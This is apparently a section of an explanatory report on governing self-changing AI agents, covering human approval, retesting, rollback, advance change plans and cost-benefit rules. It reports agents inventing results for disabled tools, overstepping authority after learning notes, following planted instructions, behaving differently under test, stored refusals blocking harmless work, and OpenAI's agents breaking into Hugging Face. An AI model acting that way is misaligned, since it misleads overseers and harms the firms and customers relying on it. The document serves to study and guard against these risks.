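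A warning helped much less in the AFlow workflow, where one step picks the best of several answers. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to that step to avoid unsafe answers, the share of malicious requests fulfilled fell from 83.1% to 77.5%, still well above the original workflow's 54.4%. They also had to find the step causing the problem before they could add the warning, and an agent that keeps reorganising its work may later create another such step.

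A warning is unlikely to be enough for an agent that has retrained its own model, so Shao and colleagues tried further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the model was retrained. The repair also required outside data, computing time and human supervision, which removes part of the reason for letting an agent train itself. How the agent trains may matter more than the repair. In a comparison on another model, 63.5% of responses were safe after training by reward, compared with 52.25% after training on copies of the model's own correct solutions.

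Another approach is to let the agent remember what it has refused. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals limit later harm, even when the memory also contains successful attempts at harmful tasks. However, they found that stored refusals also make the agent decline harmless work, which reduces the benefit of letting it adapt. For example, an invoice agent with a memory full of queried invoices might start querying routine ones for £300.

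A firm could instead have the agent retrieve fewer memories at a time. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, agents given seven or nine memories per task behaved less safely than those given one or three. Setting this limit takes one line of configuration, but fewer memories will presumably also give the agent less help with ordinary tasks.

Instructions and warnings in a prompt work only if the model receives and follows them. Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait when its program shortened a long conversation. Such instructions are worth having because they take so little effort to add, but a firm shouldn't rely on them to protect its bank account.

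### What a person can approve

A reviewer can approve a single action or a change to the agent, such as a new skill. Nous Research lists command approval among Hermes Agent's security features, separately from the settings that hold new skills for review. A reviewer approving a command sees one action with its details filled in, such as a £6,200 payment to a named supplier, but to approve a skill they have to imagine every case in which the agent might use it.

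Approving a skill once is less work in the long run than approving each use. If the agent uses a skill 40 times a month and each approval takes half a minute, the approvals take 20 minutes every month, whereas a careful review of the skill might take 20 minutes once. But a mistake in that review affects every later use. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending customer data outside the firm, approving each one is safer.

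New tools are the easier kind of change to review because software can do part of the review. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for known weaknesses before the agent may keep it, then having a second model check whether the tool is safe in each new setting. The second check is meant for cases like the tool that removed names from customer records but left identifying details in medical ones. They did not test either step. The cyber agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, so a tool the agent had just written would not run until someone added it to the list.

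Scanning cannot show whether a note in an agent's memory will cause trouble. The note "This supplier's invoices are always accurate" contains no faulty code and may be true, but it might lead the agent to stop checking that supplier's invoices against the payment limit. A reviewer has to know how the firm works to see that risk.

### The person who approves

Before counting the reviewer's time, the approval-gated invoice agent in the earlier example is 23 hours a month ahead of the frozen one, while the freely self-building agent is 15 hours ahead. Approval is therefore worth having only if the review takes less than 8 hours a month. If the agent proposes 60 changes a month, that means an average of less than 8 minutes for each.

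Whether 8 minutes is enough depends on the share of harmful changes the reviewer catches. If one proposal in 30 is harmful, there are 24 harmful proposals a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets two or three through, and one who catches 70% lets about seven through.

Reviewers tend to become less careful over time. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, and considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* adds that approval becomes less effective when reviewers are tired of alerts, routinely approve requests or cannot inspect long chains of reasoning. If one proposal in 30 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time. She also finishes her queue quickly and never annoys her colleagues, so neither she nor her manager would notice from her daily work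 that the safeguard had stopped working.

Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included a human approver in their experiments, so their results don't show what share of bad proposals an approver would catch. A firm can measure this for its own approvers by planting proposals it knows to be bad, which is one way to carry out the regular audits of human oversight that IMDA recommends. If an approver catches 14 of 20 planted proposals, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The firm would have to repeat the exercise to get a useful figure. The planted proposals should resemble the subtle note about skipping checks, since almost anyone would reject a skill called "delete all backups".

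A reviewer can use the same hours better by spending more time on high-stakes proposals. Suppose 48 of the 60 proposals are plain facts about suppliers and 12 involve code, money or permissions. Spending one minute on each fact and 20 minutes on each of the others would take 4.8 hours, compared with 5 hours if every proposal got 5 minutes. IMDA and the cyber agencies recommend concentrating human approval on high-stakes actions, and IMDA describes continuous oversight of everything agents do as "impractical at scale".

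The agent should not sort the proposals itself, because it might file the note about skipping checks under supplier facts, and the month's most dangerous proposal would then get only one minute of review. A fixed rule is cruder but safer. It could send every script to the longer review, along with any note that mentions limits, approvals or exceptions.

The reviewer should also see the change itself, not just the agent's description of it. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a disabled tool, to see whether the agents would invent a result. GPT-4.1 invented results in 60% of tasks without memory and 70% with it, and a large Qwen model's rate rose from about 63% to 73%. The rise is only three tasks for each model, but even the rates without memory are reason enough not to accept an agent's word that a new tool passed its tests.

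A second model could do some of the reviewing. The cyber agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action of moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Shao and colleagues offer some indirect support. They had people and a model judge whether agents' responses were unsafe, and the two disagreed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each agent. However, those judges were told what to look for in actions the agent had already taken, while a reviewer has to predict the effects of a proposed change. A model may miss the same things as a tired person, and if it also wrote the proposal, it will probably overlook whatever it missed when writing it.

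### Retesting after each change

Retesting is also meant to stop bad changes before they take effect. The work it requires grows with the number of changes, and for an agent that makes many changes it can outweigh the benefit.

In Zhao and colleagues' household experiment, the agents learned from 269 harmless tasks. After every 20 of these, the researchers retested them on 269 harmful tasks, which comes to roughly 13 test tasks for each task the agents learned from. Because of the cost of repeated testing, the agents in the web experiment learned from only 106 of the 812 available tasks.

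An invoice agent that handles 500 invoices a month and changes itself after every 20 would need 25 rounds of testing a month. With 300 test cases at $0.20 each, close to the cost of a task for Fan and colleagues' agent without learning, testing would cost $1,500 a month. Self-change saves this firm 30 hours of work but adds 15 hours of cleaning up, so the tests could easily cost more than the savings they protect. Testing all the month's changes together would cost $60, but the agent would wait up to a month to use each lesson, and if the batch failed, someone would have to find out which change caused the failure.

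Comparing each new version of an agent with the original prevents small declines from adding up unnoticed. It requires no extra testing, since the firm already has the original's score. Zhao and colleagues let one agent learn for more than 800 steps, during which the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from about 52% to a little over 55%. A test comparing each version with the one before would have found almost nothing, because each difference was far smaller than the random variation between runs. If a firm accepts any version that scores no more than one percentage point worse than the last, the agent could be 20 points worse after 20 changes and still have passed every test.

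The cyber agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, so even a well-designed test can give a false impression. This is a good reason to build test cases from real invoices, including some that might prompt the agent to exceed its authority.

### Version records and rollback

Rollback can stop an error from recurring once someone notices it, but it cannot prevent an unauthorised action or undo a leak. If an agent learns something wrong that costs the firm £200 a day, restoring the earlier version on day 3 instead of day 30 saves £5,400.

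*Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* points out that a complete rollback has to restore the agent's memory as well as its code. If a firm removes a refund tool but leaves the note that recommends refunds, the agent could use the note to build the tool again. For each change, the draft recommends recording the previous version, the evidence that prompted the change, the test results, who authorised it and which version to return to. A firm can also use this record to find other changes based on the same bad evidence.

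The agent should not be able to alter the record of its own changes. Shao and colleagues recommend a log of all self-changes that nobody can edit afterwards, clearly marked safe versions, and a rollback procedure that the firm has tested. They report no measured effects for these or any other items on their deployment checklist, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient.

The main drawback of rollback is that it also discards the good lessons the agent has learned since the restored version. If the agent picked up a bad rule in week 10 and someone discovers it in week 16, returning to the week 9 version deletes every useful note made since then. Judging by Shao and colleagues' tests, removing all of SE-Agent's stored strategies would lower its success rate on repairs from 60% back to 46%, and restoring AFlow's original workflow would lower its accuracy on programming problems from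 93.3% to 81.6%. Reversing only the bad change preserves the rest, provided nothing later was built on it. This is practical with notes and scripts, which are separate files, but seldom possible with a retrained model, where one lesson is spread across billions of numbers.

An agent can also relearn bad behaviour after a rollback. The refund agent's customers will still give high ratings when they get refunds, so it may well be granting unwarranted refunds again within weeks. The firm has to change the feedback too, for instance by counting a refund as a success only if it followed the policy.

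### Two sets of official guidance

Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update added case studies and practices on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. The cyber agencies published their guidance on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved.

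Both documents recommend narrow access, gradual deployment, continuous monitoring and human approval where the stakes are high. They differ on how much work to give an agent. The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. IMDA advises organisations to judge the risk by the scope of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. Organisations then choose a level of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes and audits afterwards.

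The two approaches differ considerably for an invoice agent. Paying suppliers is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive, so a firm that followed the cyber agencies strictly might let the agent prepare payments but not send them. IMDA uses a nearly identical case as an example of an agent that operates while a human approves, with approval needed only for payments above a set amount. A firm would get more out of its agent under IMDA's approach, but the firm would depend more on choosing that amount well.

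If a self-building agent may use only approved tools and versions, as the cyber agencies advise, it cannot freely put its own tools into service, so it has to be approval-gated or frozen. A firm that follows this advice still has to decide how to control the agent's memory, because a list of approved tools does not cover its notes, and notes caused the most striking failures in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

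### Plans approved in advance

Medical device regulators faced this problem before most firms did. A device that reads scans may improve with more data, but a significant change normally requires a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

The FDA's guidance for AI software asks the maker for a plan with three parts. The first describes the modifications the maker intends to make. The second sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a modification must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker can then make changes that follow the plan without applying again.

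Suppose a company sells software that detects lung nodules. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many nodules on a fixed set of scans as the old one and raises no more false alarms. The plan would not cover retraining the software to detect heart disease, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes explicit provision for systems that continue to learn: changes that the provider determined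 in advance, and described in the technical documentation, do not count as substantial modifications. (This test is separate from the one for product liability, although the name is the same.)

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reported when amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026 that the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An invoice agent would not normally be high-risk, so its deployer would adopt such a plan by choice.

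Advance plans are poorly suited to the most ambitious self-building agents. A plan has to specify what will change and how to test it. At Nakajima's level 3, an agent builds tools for needs that nobody has mentioned, so nobody can describe those tools or write tests for them beforehand. No regulator would accept a plan broad enough to allow "any improvement to invoice handling", and a firm that wrote such a plan for itself would not be approving any specific change.

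But much of what an agent usefully learns is unexpected only in its details. Nobody could have predicted in January that a certain supplier would start billing in euros, yet anyone could have predicted that suppliers' currencies would change. A firm can therefore write its plan around kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Facts about a supplier's currency, format or contacts | Takes effect at once; staff check a sample each month |
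| Scripts that only read files | Take effect after a scan and a fixed set of tests |
| Rules about when to check, query or skip something | A person approves each one |
| New access, higher limits, changes to the plan itself | The agent may only ask |

Such a plan keeps most of the gain from local knowledge and spares the reviewer dozens of trivial decisions. Changes nobody foresaw take longer, because they go to a person by default. The firm also has to check that each change is really the kind it appears to be, since a "fact" that one supplier never makes mistakes is in effect a rule about checking.

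## Deciding whether the gain is worth the risk

Once a firm has chosen its safeguards, it can put the gain, the added risk and the cost of oversight into one comparison. A self-building agent is worth having if

n × g > n × d × L + C

- n is the number of tasks a year.
- g is the adaptability gain per task, before oversight costs and losses from unauthorised actions.
- d is the added risk per task: the self-building agent's rate of unauthorised actions minus the frozen agent's.
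- L is the average loss from an unauthorised action, including losses to outsiders if the firm is willing to count them.
- C is the yearly cost of oversight beyond what a frozen agent would need, such as retesting and keeping old versions.

The formula works only if an unauthorised action costs the same whichever agent takes it. If self-change also makes these actions more expensive, the firm has to work out each agent's expected loss and subtract the frozen agent's from the self-changing agent's. If each agent takes ten unauthorised actions a year, d is zero. But if the average loss is $1,000 for the frozen agent and $3,000 for the self-changing one, self-change still costs $20,000 a year.

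### A worked case

The figures in this example are invented. A company's customer-service agent handles 200,000 requests a year. Self-change is worth $0.50 per request, the amount the company would save if staff had to redo five fewer requests in every hundred at $10 each. Oversight costs $40,000 a year, and the average unauthorised action costs $2,000. The frozen agent almost never takes an unauthorised action, so d is almost equal to the self-building agent's rate of unauthorised actions.

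The benefit is $100,000 a year, which leaves $60,000 after oversight. The company breaks even when unauthorised actions use up that margin:

d = (n × g − C) / (n × L) = 60,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.00015

The company breaks even at 30 unauthorised actions a year, or one in about 6,700 tasks. With 10 a year, it is $40,000 better off than with the frozen agent, and with 50 it is $40,000 worse off.

The company needs about 20,000 tasks by a single version, with no unauthorised actions, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 6,700 (by the rule of three). At this volume, that takes just over five weeks. An agent that changes every week completes only about 3,850 tasks between changes. Even if none of those tasks involves an unauthorised action, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 156 a year, five times the break-even number.

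The company could accept weaker evidence by using the average rate it should expect. If it starts with no view about the agent, that average after 3,850 clean tasks is about 52 unauthorised actions a year, which is still too many. Keeping the agent unchanged for a fortnight would lower the average to 26. The company could then justify fortnightly changes based on the average, but not with 95% confidence.

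The stricter standard also rules out good agents. A version that takes 15 unauthorised actions a year leaves the company $30,000 better off, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 20,000 tasks without one.

### Adding a rare, very large loss

So far every loss has been close to $2,000. Suppose letting the agent change itself also adds a small yearly chance of a $5 million loss, for instance because it might learn to send customer records to the wrong people.

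| Added yearly chance of the $5 million loss | Expected cost a year | Left of the $60,000 margin | Ordinary unauthorised actions the company can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 | 30 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5 |
| 2% | $100,000 | −$40,000 | None |

A 1% annual chance of such a loss nearly cancels the margin, and a 2% chance reverses it. Nobody can tell from experience which rate applies. Even if a hundred companies ran the same agent for a year without such a loss, the result would be consistent with either rate, because it has a 37% chance of happening at the lower rate and a 13% chance at the higher one.

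The 1% case also makes the ordinary risk harder to rule out. The company can now tolerate only one unauthorised action in 40,000 tasks. To show a rate that low, it needs 120,000 tasks without an unauthorised action, which means more than seven months without a change to the agent.

### The approval-gated agent on the same figures

Suppose approval lowers the benefit to $0.45 per task, because useful changes have to wait and the reviewer rejects some of them. Review costs another $20,000 a year. Before any losses, the approval-gated agent is $30,000 a year ahead of the frozen one, half the lead of the freely self-building agent. But the reviewer stops 70% of the changes that would have led to unauthorised actions, which cuts the losses by 70%.

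If the freely self-building agent would take N unauthorised actions a year, and there is no risk of the $5 million loss, the two agents are ahead of the frozen one by

free: 60,000 − 2,000N

gated: 30,000 − 600N

The free agent is the best choice if N is below about 21. Between 21 and 50, approval is worth its cost. Above 50, the company should keep the frozen agent. Adding the rare loss favours approval much sooner, as the results for N = 10 show:

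| Added yearly chance of the $5 million loss | Freely self-building | Approval-gated |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$40,000 | +$24,000 |
| 1% | −$10,000 | +$9,000 |
| 2% | −$60,000 | −$6,000 |

In the last row, the gated agent would break even if the reviewer caught 75% of the bad changes instead of 70%. A company that tested its reviewer with twenty planted proposals couldn't tell those two rates apart either. The table also uses the same catch rate for the one change that leads to a $5 million leak as for bad rules about refunds, which may well overstate the reviewer's chance of stopping that change.

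A fixed test can do some of this work with fewer resources. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write new rules for themselves after failures, but a program outside the agent decided whether to keep each rule. The program reran up to three failed cases and two that had previously gone well, and kept the rule only if it improved a failed case and made nothing the program measured noticeably worse. The agents did tasks in office apps and on the command line, and handled customer service for an airline and a shop.

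With this gate, agents scored higher than the same agents without self-change in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance. So requiring approval doesn't have to eliminate all of the gain from self-change. The program rejected 383 rules after rerunning old cases, and 211 of them had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. An agent that kept every rule that solved the immediate problem would have kept all 211.

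*How much* a change has to fix before it is safe to keep depends on how good the agent already is. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides tasks into those the agent currently fails, a share Z, and those it does well. If a change alters average performance on the second group by no more than δ, the agent is sure to improve by at least γ overall when

Z × (average improvement on failed tasks) ≥ γ + (1 − Z) × δ

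If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and a change could make it fail up to 2% of the tasks it now completes, the change must fix at least 18% of the failures before the firm can be sure it does no harm overall. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the change must fix at least 38% of the failures. Changing itself is therefore a bigger risk for a good agent than for a poor one.

Both methods protect only the qualities that someone measures. Tayebati and colleagues measured how reliably the agents did their tasks, so a rule that helped an agent finish more refunds by ignoring the refund policy could pass their gate. They note that a firm could add permission checks to the gate. A rule also takes effect while it is on trial, so the agent could exceed its authority during the trial.

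### Gain and risk in one experiment

Most studies measure either what agents gain from changing themselves or what goes wrong, which makes it hard to put real numbers into the formula. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) measured both on one set of simulated banking tasks. The agents learned only from harmless tasks. Li and Zhu then tested them on new harmless tasks and on tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in text the agent might read, such as a transaction description. They counted an unauthorised change whenever the accounts ended up in a state the user's request didn't justify, for example with a payment to the wrong person.

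| How the agent learned | Harmless tasks done correctly | Attacked tasks with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (frozen) | 74.1% | 58.3% |
| SkillOpt: edits a written skill | 83.7% | 68.5% |
| ReasoningBank: recalls lessons from the most similar past task | 85.9% | 59.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory: follows routines drawn from past successes | 75.6% | 71.4% |

SkillOpt gained 9.6 points but increased unauthorised changes by 10.2 points. ReasoningBank gained more and increased them by about one point, which could be due to chance. The risk added by learning therefore depends a great deal on the method, which a deployer can choose.

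SkillOpt's added risk came from sensible advice in its skills, which was to check past transactions and referenced files before acting. This helped the agent with ordinary tasks, but it also led the agent to read the planted instructions more often (in 94.3% of attacked tasks, up from 82.0%). Once it had read them, the agent was slightly less likely than before to carry out the attacker's goal. Each new skill had to pass a fixed test before approval, but the test measured task success, so the advice passed.

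Whether SkillOpt is worth the risk depends on how often attacks occur. If a correct task is worth $10 and an unauthorised change costs $2,000, as in the worked case, SkillOpt's gain covers its added losses if fewer than about one task in 200 contains an attack. For ReasoningBank, the limit is about one in 20. Neither figure includes the cost of oversight. The results come from a single model tested on 15 kinds of task with no defences against the attacks, so they are more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating what a real bank would gain or lose.

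The third method shows why a firm should always look at both columns. In its original form, Agent Workflow Memory wrote its routines in a format that stopped the agent from using its tools properly. The agent did only 31.9% of the harmless tasks correctly, so the fall in unauthorised changes to 21.7% was less of a safety improvement than it looks. The figures in the table are for Li and Zhu's repaired version.

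### Three decision rules

In the worked case, the company chose whichever option had the highest expected value. This rule uses all the available information and is hard to beat when losses are frequent and small, because good and bad years average out. It works less well for a loss that would end the company. A 1% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $50,000, but a company worth $1 million can survive only the smaller loss.

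Bankruptcy can make the risk look worth taking because it caps what the owners can lose. If they can lose only the company's $1 million, a 2% annual chance of the $5 million loss costs them an expected $20,000 a year instead of $100,000, so letting the agent change itself appears to leave them $40,000 a year better off.

Another rule is to cap the worst loss first, then maximise the gain. Suppose the company removes the agent's ability to read customer records in bulk, which rules out the $5 million leak but lowers the benefit of self-change from $0.50 to $0.40 per task. The margin is now $40,000, whether the chance of the leak would have been 1% or 2%. The cap is worthwhile if that chance was above 0.4%, so the company can decide without an estimate it can't get, as long as it has reason to think the danger isn't negligible.

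Several writers on self-changing agents recommend limiting what an agent can do. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls for spending or physical limits on consequential actions because rollback can undo only some of their effects. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that an agent earn authority up to a fixed limit. It points out that users authorise an agent with a particular memory, set of tools and workflow, all of which may later change. A permission granted once is therefore not enough, and neither is one that the agent can adjust itself.

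Capping works only when the firm can remove the dangerous access and still get the job done. An agent that has to read every customer's file could leak them all, but so could a frozen agent or a human employee in the same job, and a strict cap would rule out all three. The firm also has to use judgement to set the cap, and because the cap doesn't depend on how likely a loss is, the firm might reject a very useful agent over a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. A cap can also allow too much risk. If 50 copies of an agent share one memory and each can lose at most $100,000, a single bad lesson could still cost $5 million.

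The third rule is to refuse some kinds of self-change regardless of their expected value. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* includes one such ban, the principle that an agent should not grant itself wider permissions. A firm can apply this kind of ban without estimating probabilities, and it can usually check whether the agent has broken it.

A ban also protects the firm from being too optimistic. Each request for wider access has a visible benefit, such as two hours saved a month, while the risk is small and vague. A manager who weighs the requests one at a time could reasonably grant them all and end up with an agent that can access everything.

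Refusing certain kinds of change doesn't prevent a permitted change from having the same harmful effect. The note about skipping one supplier's usual checks altered no permissions, but it led the agent to ignore its payment limit. A ban can also remain in place after the reason for it has gone. If a firm bans agents from retraining themselves because it has no good way to test the result, it will keep the ban even after someone develops a good test, unless it reviews the ban from time to time.

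A firm can combine all three rules by refusing changes to the agent's authority, capping the losses the agent can incur, and choosing the remaining option with the highest expected value.

### The case for refusal

Some researchers would refuse much more than this. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

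1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. Risks to people increase with the control they give up.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override the control that remains.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.
5. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The first premise is almost true by definition. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of agent, ranging from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next, to one that writes and runs new code. At each higher level, the system decides something that a person decided at the level below.

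Mitchell and colleagues support the second premise by asking how more autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They draw on product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, so they give reasons for the risks they list but don't measure how often those risks occur. They accept that more autonomy has benefits as well as risks for some of these values, because it can make agents more helpful, efficient and relevant to the user.

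The third premise is true of an agent that can escape its constraints, but much less clearly true of one that writes scripts under an account whose permissions it can't expand. Mitchell and colleagues also mention nuclear false alarms, including one in 1980 when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions that could kill millions, but it gives little guidance about lower-stakes decisions such as refunds.

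Much therefore depends on the fourth premise. Mitchell and colleagues compare full autonomy with "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control, such as an approval-gated agent. The premise looks wrong if full autonomy is instead compared with having no agent. The experiments on learning agents mostly measure the benefit of learning, not the extra benefit of learning without approval, so nobody has yet shown that the premise is false. In the worked case, that extra benefit was $30,000 a year before losses, but the figures were invented.

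The argument covers fewer self-building agents than its title suggests. An agent that only stores notes writes no code, so it isn't fully autonomous in this sense, even though notes were enough to lead the simulated customer-service agent towards wrongful refunds. An agent that keeps its own scripts would be fully autonomous if the test is whether it "creates and executes new code", but not if the code must also go beyond predefined constraints.

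The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists, reached a similar conclusion from a different premise, that unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, within our lifetimes. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". It adds that the risk of losing control could grow greatly as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence.

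The statement doesn't explain why self-improvement should be banned separately. The reason is presumably that a self-improving system could become too capable for people to control before anyone has checked it. If the resulting loss is permanent and enormous, no yearly gain can make up for it, and waiting for evidence of how likely it is could mean acting too late.

IDAIS also puts the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the line. This requirement would be almost enough on its own to rule out an agent that changes every week. The company in the worked case couldn't even show a rate below one in 6,700.

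Read literally, the ban covers an invoice agent that improves itself slightly by noting that a supplier bills in euros, but the scientists had other systems in mind. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the meeting as being about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match people at most kinds of work. The statement itself gives new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as an example of what a system shouldn't create unaided. A firm can therefore accept the whole argument and still let its invoice agent take notes.

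Later versions of the idea are closer to this reading. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, an appeal for international red lines launched in September 2025, describes them as bans on what is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One of its examples is a system that can "significantly" improve itself without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" excludes the euro note, though somebody would have to decide where significant improvement begins. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, and it cites a promise by leading AI companies to define risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which resembles a cap more than a refusal because of that exception.

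Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that this later IDAIS declaration is mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the challenges ahead.

### Replies to the case for refusal

Refusal means giving up benefits, and how much a company loses depends on what it refuses. If the agent in the worked case never overstepped, a company that kept the frozen version would lose $60,000 a year. Where the work is medical or scientific, people outside the company would lose too. If the company rules out only unapproved changes, it can still run the gated agent and loses $30,000 instead. It also misses some lessons that would have made the agent safer, or at least learns them later.

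Firms also cite competition as a reason to adopt self-building agents. If a rival adopts them and cuts its prices, a firm that refuses may lose business without making the world any safer. In the worked case, though, the rival's advantage over a firm with a gated agent is at most $0.15 per task, and it disappears if the rival's ungated agent takes unauthorised actions often enough.

A rival's success is also poor evidence that the risk was worth taking. With a 2% yearly chance of the $5 million loss, the rival has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and would look like the better-run company throughout. When most of the loss would fall on outsiders, each firm gains by taking the risk while the public bears it, so competition is a reason for a rule that binds every firm. The campaigners for red lines want an international agreement partly for this reason.

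A more fundamental reply is that the danger comes from what an agent has access to, whether or not it changes itself. In Li and Zhu's experiment, the frozen agent made unauthorised changes in 58.3% of attacked tasks, and SkillOpt raised that by 10.2 percentage points. A bank that banned learning but left the agent's access unchanged would still have most of the risk. If the bank instead made it impossible to pay a new recipient without confirmation, both agents would become much safer.

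For office agents this reply is largely right, and it leaves less disagreement than the titles suggest. If the firm can prevent an agent from gaining authority as it gains capabilities, the agent stays within predefined constraints, and Mitchell and colleagues' argument no longer fully applies to it.

But capability and authority can't be kept fully apart. Two tools that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* lists checking such combinations as an open problem, along with withdrawing permissions when what they depended on changes. The reply also assumes that the controls hold, but they failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A firm can't simply assume that limits on access will work for the far more capable systems that worried the scientists in Beijing, because those systems might learn to defeat them.

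### What firms choose now

*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports a survey of 505 decision makers at large companies, conducted for the advisory firm HFS Research in partnership with the technology company Infosys. In 60% of these companies, even the most advanced agent only carries out a single task or a fixed series of steps, such as processing an invoice and sending it for approval. Only 16% have an agent that works across the whole enterprise.

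They are also careful with data. Only 12% are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, while 53% allow access only for defined uses and the rest are stricter.

The survey didn't cover whether the agents change themselves, so it can't show how many firms have chosen a frozen, gated or free agent. It does show how much authority firms are willing to give agents, which is relevant to whether they would let an agent extend its own authority.

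The figures could reflect caution. Das and Aryan (2026) read them that way in a newspaper report, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, which describes companies as assuming that agents may stray. One executive they quote, Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai, would let agents take some actions directly, require confirmation for others and make a third group unavailable to the model. This combines refusal with approval, much like the rules above. When Daher and colleagues asked leaders what held them back from delegating more of their own work, 40% were worried that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance.

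Other answers suggest that many firms aren't ready. The most common barrier, named by 44%, is that their data and infrastructure can't support autonomous agents. A lack of training in working with agents was a main difficulty for 40%. In 28% of firms, several departments share responsibility, with fragmented or competing mandates. In an earlier Infosys survey of more than 1,500 executives, 95% of companies had experienced AI incidents and only 2% had adequate controls, according to CIOL's *Infosys Report*.

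Daher and colleagues lean towards explaining companies' caution as immaturity. Of the 6% of companies they call pioneers, 59% are comfortable giving agents broad access to data, compared with 7% of the companies that have barely started. This suggests that caution fades with experience, but there are only about 30 pioneers, and comfort with autonomous decisions is one of the characteristics that Daher and colleagues use to describe them, so trusting companies were always likely to end up in that group. Infosys also sells services for deploying agents, so it benefits if companies see their caution as a problem to fix.

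The pioneers are the only group to rank cybersecurity as the top barrier, followed by legal and regulatory limits, while every other group ranks data and infrastructure first. Companies that have solved the practical problems apparently still worry about risk.

A company can also be both immature and prudent. If it can't trace what its agents do and hasn't decided who is responsible for them, it is right to keep them on narrow tasks, because its d is unknown and its C would be high. Its g may also be close to zero, since 28% of the companies reported no measurable value from agents so far. It will be easier to judge whether companies are prudent once the practical obstacles are gone. In a separate survey of 545 senior executives, HFS Research (2026) found that companies expect to scale agents across the business within 17 months on average. Only 25% of companies in the Infosys survey gave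 competitors' use of agents as a reason for pursuing them.
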